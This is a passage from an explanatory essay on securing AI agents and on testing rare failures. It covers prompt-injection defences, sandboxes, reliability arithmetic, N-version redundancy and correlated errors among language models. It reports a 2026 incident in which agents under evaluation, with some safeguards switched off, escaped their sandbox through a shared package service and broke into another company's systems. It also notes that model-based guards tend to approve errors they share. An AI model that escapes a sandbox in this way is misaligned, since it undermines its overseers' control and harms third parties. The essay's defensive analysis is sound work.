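Restrictions also make agents less useful. In the paper's safest design for a programming agent, the agent sees other people's code and documentation only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of limited length. An attacker could hardly fit an instruction into the list, but the agent loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that developers can secure agents built for a particular application, but that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable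 guarantees while they depend on current language models.

*AutoDojo* supports the idea that giving an agent more freedom increases the risk. It grouped banking tasks by how much the user left for the agent to decide. Without a defence, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most to the agent, and 13.9% of the time when the user fully specified the request.

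### Protection in current products

Companies combine several of these methods. Claude Code uses a model to assess proposed actions, along with permission rules and an optional sandbox that limits which files and networks a program can reach. OpenAI advises users in its documentation to enable only the connections to other services that the current task needs, which leaves users to apply least privilege themselves. Google's Gemini disables some tools under certain conditions, but Christodorescu and colleagues report that an attacker can get around this with several layers of instructions.

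CaMeL and the design patterns are for developers, and in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* Willison regrets that they do not help end users. By August 2026, Willison (2026) had concluded that a sandbox was the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. He recommended restricting its network access and keeping passwords and keys out of its reach. He was discussing a case in which Claude Code's automatic safety check let a malicious program start, then blocked Claude's command to stop it after Claude noticed the problem.

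A sandbox also has to withstand the agent itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, working on internal evaluations with some safeguards switched off, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker was directing the agents. The sandbox blocked direct internet connections, but the agents could use a shared service for downloading software packages, and that service could make outside requests for them.

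*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes such incidents to the implementation, because the engineers had not applied complete mediation and least privilege to the shared service. Some people take them as evidence that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently capable agent. In Hardy's terms, the package service was the confused deputy, since it used its own network access on behalf of agents that had none. The service was conventional software, so engineers could repair it with conventional methods, but they would have to find every other service that an agent might use in the same way.

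## What testing and redundancy can show about rare failures

After repairing a system, engineers still need to know how often it is likely to fail. Running it and counting the failures works well for common failures, but for rare ones the running time soon becomes impractically long, whether or not the system has machine-learned components.

### How many tests without a failure

Suppose that a system fails each test with probability p, and that the tests are independent. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, an engineer needs enough tests that a system with failure probability p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

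(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so

n ≈ 3/p.

To support a claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, an engineer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the engineer needs about 4,700 in all.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers have to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

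The most critical systems in an airliner are usually required to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies for 30 years, a system with this failure rate has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once somewhere in the fleet, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

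They also calculate what an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer must already have seen the system run for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years, without one. This is less than 340,000 years only because even odds are a weaker standard than 95% confidence.

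Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA engineers, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that a single test system that just met a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure.

### Repairing faults and testing again

Developers normally repair a program when it fails and then keep testing, so its reliability grows. Statistical models can extrapolate this growth, but the testing would still take far too long. Butler and Finelli used data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement for a flight-control system, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

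The returns from testing diminish because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

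A repair can introduce a new fault, and ruling this out by testing requires running the repaired program for a long time. The problem is bigger for a learned model because retraining can change answers unrelated to the repair. Unless engineers can show that the old and new versions behave alike, they can't count the old version's test time toward the new one.

Testing can be much faster than real use if the system rarely receives input. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second would need only 1.3 years of testing. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs every second, so testing it cannot be much faster than real use.

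An image classifier can process millions of stored photographs quickly, but testing it requires someone to know the right answer for each one. Supporting a claim of fewer than one error in a million takes three million correct labels. The tests also have to be independent. A minute of video at 30 images a second contains 1,800 images, but they all show much the same street, so they count as far fewer than 1,800 tests.

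### Tests that match use

The 3/p rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample from the system's operational profile. Bloomfield and Rushby call this requirement very demanding, even for a modest claim of one failure in 1,000. Engineers need an accurate profile, a way to sample from it, test equipment that reproduces the system's real environment, and a way to judge every result correctly.

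Suppose a car's camera system misreads one foggy scene in 100 and makes no other mistakes. If fog appears in 0.1% of the test scenes, the system fails once in 100,000 tests on average and has a 74% chance of passing all of 30,000 tests. If it passes, its makers can claim fewer than one failure in 10,000. But on a coast where 5% of scenes are foggy, it fails once in 2,000 scenes, which is five times the limit they claimed.

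Engineers often deal with this kind of uncertainty by building in a margin. If a bridge holds more weight in a test than it will ever carry in use, they can trust it with less. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software has no such scale of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events, not when some quantity gets too high. They wrote that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. Learned models have the same problem, since a network that works in heavy fog may still fail in light fog with a low sun.

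An attacker does not pick inputs at random, so engineers have to assess a system's resistance to attack by other means, such as the adaptive attacks Nasr and colleagues used.

Simulation can supply more test conditions than a road, but it raises the question of whether the simulator is accurate. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart in a fully virtual world and on rollers in a laboratory. In the laboratory they put up a panel with a picture of a car, and the vision program often classified the whole panel as a bed and some of the equipment in the room as a fridge. The cart sometimes braked for a stationary object at a safe distance.

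The white space around the printed car probably caused the bed error, which had not appeared in the virtual world and might not appear on a road. The timing of the virtual tests varied from run to run, so the team could not repeat a test exactly after changing the software. Many of the faults they found were in the test equipment and unrelated to machine learning. They concluded that even an expected result might not be trustworthy.

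### What miles on the road can show

Driving is the best-known application of this arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at a little over ten per billion miles. By the 3/p rule, a self-driving fleet would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this kind of calculation in 2016 and concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues quote that conclusion and use a lower human rate, two to three deaths per billion miles, which would raise the distance to between 1 and 1.5 billion miles.

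These distances assume that the cars kill no one. If they kill people slightly less often than human drivers do, the fleet needs far more miles before the difference can be distinguished from chance. If human drivers cause ten deaths per billion miles, a fleet that was truly 20% safer would typically need about 5 billion miles to show it with 95% confidence, and one that was 5% safer would need about 100 billion.

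Suppose a robotaxi company has driven 100 million miles and nobody has died. Human drivers would have caused about one death over that distance, so the record is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. It is compatible with a death rate of 30 per billion miles, three times the human rate.

The company can learn more from less serious crashes, because there are more of them. If human drivers had 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles and the company's cars had 20 over the same distance, the difference would be much too large to be chance. The comparison would still have to cover similar roads and weather, and the cars' miles would probably span several versions of the software. Fewer injuries also would not guarantee fewer deaths, because a car could avoid nearly all the ordinary collisions that people cause and still make a rare, fatal mistake that no person would make.

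Bloomfield and Rushby describe an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her for several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, though its poor response to the accident probably contributed. The case suggests that the public may not be satisfied with driverless cars that are only as safe as human drivers. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, thought that even a tenfold reduction in Germany's 3,200 annual road deaths would be nowhere near good enough if driverless cars caused the remaining 320. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think a plausible target is 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing a hundredfold improvement would take 30 billion miles of driving without a death.

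### Two channels instead of one

Redundancy seems to offer a way around the limit. Suppose two channels, such as two programs that both check whether a train may proceed, each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, they fail together once in a million demands. Engineers would then need only about 3,000 tests of each channel to support a claim that would otherwise take three million tests.

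But if a tenth of each channel's failures are shared with the other, the two fail together once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent. Removing all the failures they don't share would barely change that rate.

Two programs can share failures even if their programmers never meet. Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy and no program fails on them, while 1% are hard and each program has a one in ten chance of failing on any of these. Each program fails once in 1,000 inputs overall. Both fail on 1% × 1/10 × 1/10 of inputs, which is once in 10,000. In general, if θ is the probability that a newly written program fails on a given input, the chance that two programs both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs, or

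(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the result under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for any real task. Littlewood and Strigini say that different versions fail together partly because some inputs are harder than others and partly because people make similar mistakes.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave the same specification to nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that uses radar reflections to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could use any reference books but not discuss the task with one another.

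Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The set of tests differed for each program so that testing would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and, for each input, compared 241 results with those of another version that had already passed several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have predicted about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

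The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on every input on which the second did. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved programs from both universities, so teaching at one university does not explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that contained several of these faults.

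### The objections and the reply

Algirdas Avižienis and three of his former students rejected the experiment. Avižienis had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen and later co-wrote the 2004 taxonomy. Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the result.

The critics wrote that their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced different results. Knight and Leveson replied that none of those experiments had tested for independence. The UCLA team had counted identical faults, but programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated. One of the critics later took part in a NASA experiment that did test for independence and also rejected it.

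The critics also blamed casual programming by students and too little testing. They thought that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. Knight and Leveson pointed to their programs' failure rates, which compared well with those in the other experiments that had published any:

| Experiment | Versions | Inputs | Average failure rate of one version | Average failure rate of three with a vote |
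|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Kelly, UCLA | 18 | 100 | 27% | 20% |

Knight and Leveson acknowledge that the comparison with Kelly's experiment may be unfair, because he may have chosen difficult inputs on purpose. They also had no evidence that failures would be independent under a stricter process. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analyzed the faults further and concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce correlated failures.

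Knight and Leveson only partly answered one objection. The critics argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted every case in which a majority failed, even if the wrong outputs differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output has also failed. That is true of a system that must keep running, but their own 1986 paper describes Swedish railway signals that turn red when two programs disagree. In such a system, two wrong answers are dangerous only if they are identical, and are otherwise a nuisance.

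The table also shows that redundancy helped. Voting among three versions cut the failure rate in Knight and Leveson's experiment by a factor of about 17. If the versions had failed independently, the expected reduction would have been a factor of nearly 500. Knight and Leveson claimed that the reliability of N-version programming may be lower than the theory predicts, not that the method does not work, and they limited their claim to the one problem they had studied.

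Experiments like theirs can refute independence but cannot establish it for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If these versions failed independently, a system of three would fail about three times in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and would probably never see it. By assuming independence, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

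### Shared errors among language models

N-version programming was expensive because a company had to pay several teams to write the same program. Language models can now write extra versions at little cost, so researchers have returned to the idea. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) revisits Knight and Leveson's question with twelve models, 224 problems and five programming languages. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that programmers with the same training and reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way. Models trained on much the same public text and code could well do the same.

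Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured something close to this using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

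Random choice is a low baseline, since people and models both choose some wrong answers more often than others. The official answer may also be wrong on some questions, and good models would then agree because they are right. But Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors in a third task, where 20 models rated how well job applicants fitted a vacancy and people rated a sample for comparison.

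Their main figure covers only what happens once both models are wrong. How often that happens matters at least as much. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older index that measures it:

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 91%, the index is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%.

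Suppose a program accepts an answer only when these two models agree on it. If their errors were independent and their wrong choices random, it would accept a wrong answer on about 0.3% of questions. With an index of 0.5 and the 60% from Kim and colleagues, it would do so on 3.3%, ten times as often. This is still better than trusting one model that is wrong on 10%, but the improvement is much smaller than it would be with independent errors.

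Goel and colleagues refined the index to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to take the models' confidence into account. They found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, which gives reason to doubt that better models will be better at checking one another. Much stronger models have since replaced those used in both studies, so the similarity may be different now.

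Similarity also biases how a model judges another model's work. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the same questions, scored with an answer key, the small Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%. A model used as a guard would similarly tend to approve errors it would have made itself.

In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none.

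Faulty training data create shared errors in the same way. Suppose three networks learn to read postcodes from the same images. If the labels contain random mistakes, each network may pick up different ones, and a majority vote can correct many of them. But if the labellers marked every barred seven as a four, all three networks learn the same mistake and the vote can't correct it. Training each network on images from a different source, labelled by different people, would help more than changing the networks' design. However, it costs more, and each network gets less data unless the company collects extra.

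### What knowledge of the design adds

Airliner makers cannot test their software for 340,000 years, so they justify it with assurance cases, which combine test results with knowledge of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the checking into three tasks: showing that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that anything extra in the program does no harm. For example, a programmer might install a whole library of mathematical functions but use only two of them.

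The purpose is to become confident that the program has few faults or none, and this confidence makes the tests worth more. Suppose that engineers are 95% sure that a system has no faults, but have no idea how often it would fail if it had some. They run it for n hours without a failure. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived those n hours. The probability of a failure in the next kn hours is then

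0.05x(1 − xᵏ)/(0.95 + 0.05x).

Since nobody knows x, the cautious choice is the value that makes this largest. That gives a risk of about 1.3% for the next n hours (k = 1) and about 3.6% for the next 10n hours. For an observer who knew nothing about the system, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 50% and 91%.

Bloomfield and Rushby combine this with the fact that a new aircraft type starts with a small fleet. If the fleet flies 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough for adequate confidence in that year. The first year's experience then supports confidence in the second, when more aircraft are flying, and so on. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who led the drafting of a standard for self-driving vehicles, criticises this approach when it rests only on tests and experience, because the first customers then take the greatest risk. He accepts it when engineers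 already have good grounds for confidence.

The result of this calculation depends mostly on the 95%, so engineers need good reasons for that figure. A successful track record is not enough. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has worked in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will work again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. In 1993 they saw little evidence for the strong claims people made about their methods. Bloomfield and Rushby can point to the record of aircraft software since then, but people wrote and reviewed that software line by line.

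The calculation cannot be used for a large learned model, because it requires confidence that the system has no faults. Nobody can be 95% sure that an image classifier has no faults when it misclassifies one test picture in 100. Engineers could try to argue instead that its failure rate is below some small number, but they would need a reason to believe this apart from the tests. For ordinary software, that reason comes from understanding the design.

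### What current standards ask for instead

Standards for learned components replace some of this understanding with evidence about data, operating conditions and performance in use. UL 4600, which Koopman worked on, was first published in 2020 and covers self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. It requires a safety case but no particular mileage. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, such as how often a car passes too close to a pedestrian, and keep checking whether the real values match those assumed in the safety case. Near misses are far more common than deaths, so the developer can discover a wrong assumption before it leads to a death.

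Under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, developers derive safety requirements for the learned component and show that the training and test data suit those requirements. EASA's guidance for aviation uses the term "learning assurance" for a similar process. An applicant defines the conditions in which the component will operate, shows that the data represent those conditions, and provides evidence that the trained model will perform as well on new inputs as it did in the tests.

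Stating the operating conditions narrows the operational profile and makes it easier to sample. An engineer who knows that a landing aid will be used only at certain airports in daylight can collect pictures of those runways. But evidence about data and training is mostly evidence about how people made the model. It does not explain why the model gives a particular answer, whereas a review of the pump's code would have explained the midnight failure. It therefore has the weakness that Littlewood and Strigini found in arguments from a good development process.

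According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an older, general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but also acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult. If the safety argument relies mostly on guards, engineers can set a lower reliability target for the learned component. They can feasibly test a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, but they still have to show that the guards do not tend to fail on the same inputs as the component.

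The supplier of a general-purpose model cannot run such a test for all its customers, because there is no agreed population of uses to sample. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) holds that a claim of dependability is useful only if it is explicit, since no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. A hospital can make an explicit claim about its own use of a language model. It could draw 3,000 patient records at random, have doctors check the model's summaries, and test whether the model omits an allergy in fewer than one in 1,000. It would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.
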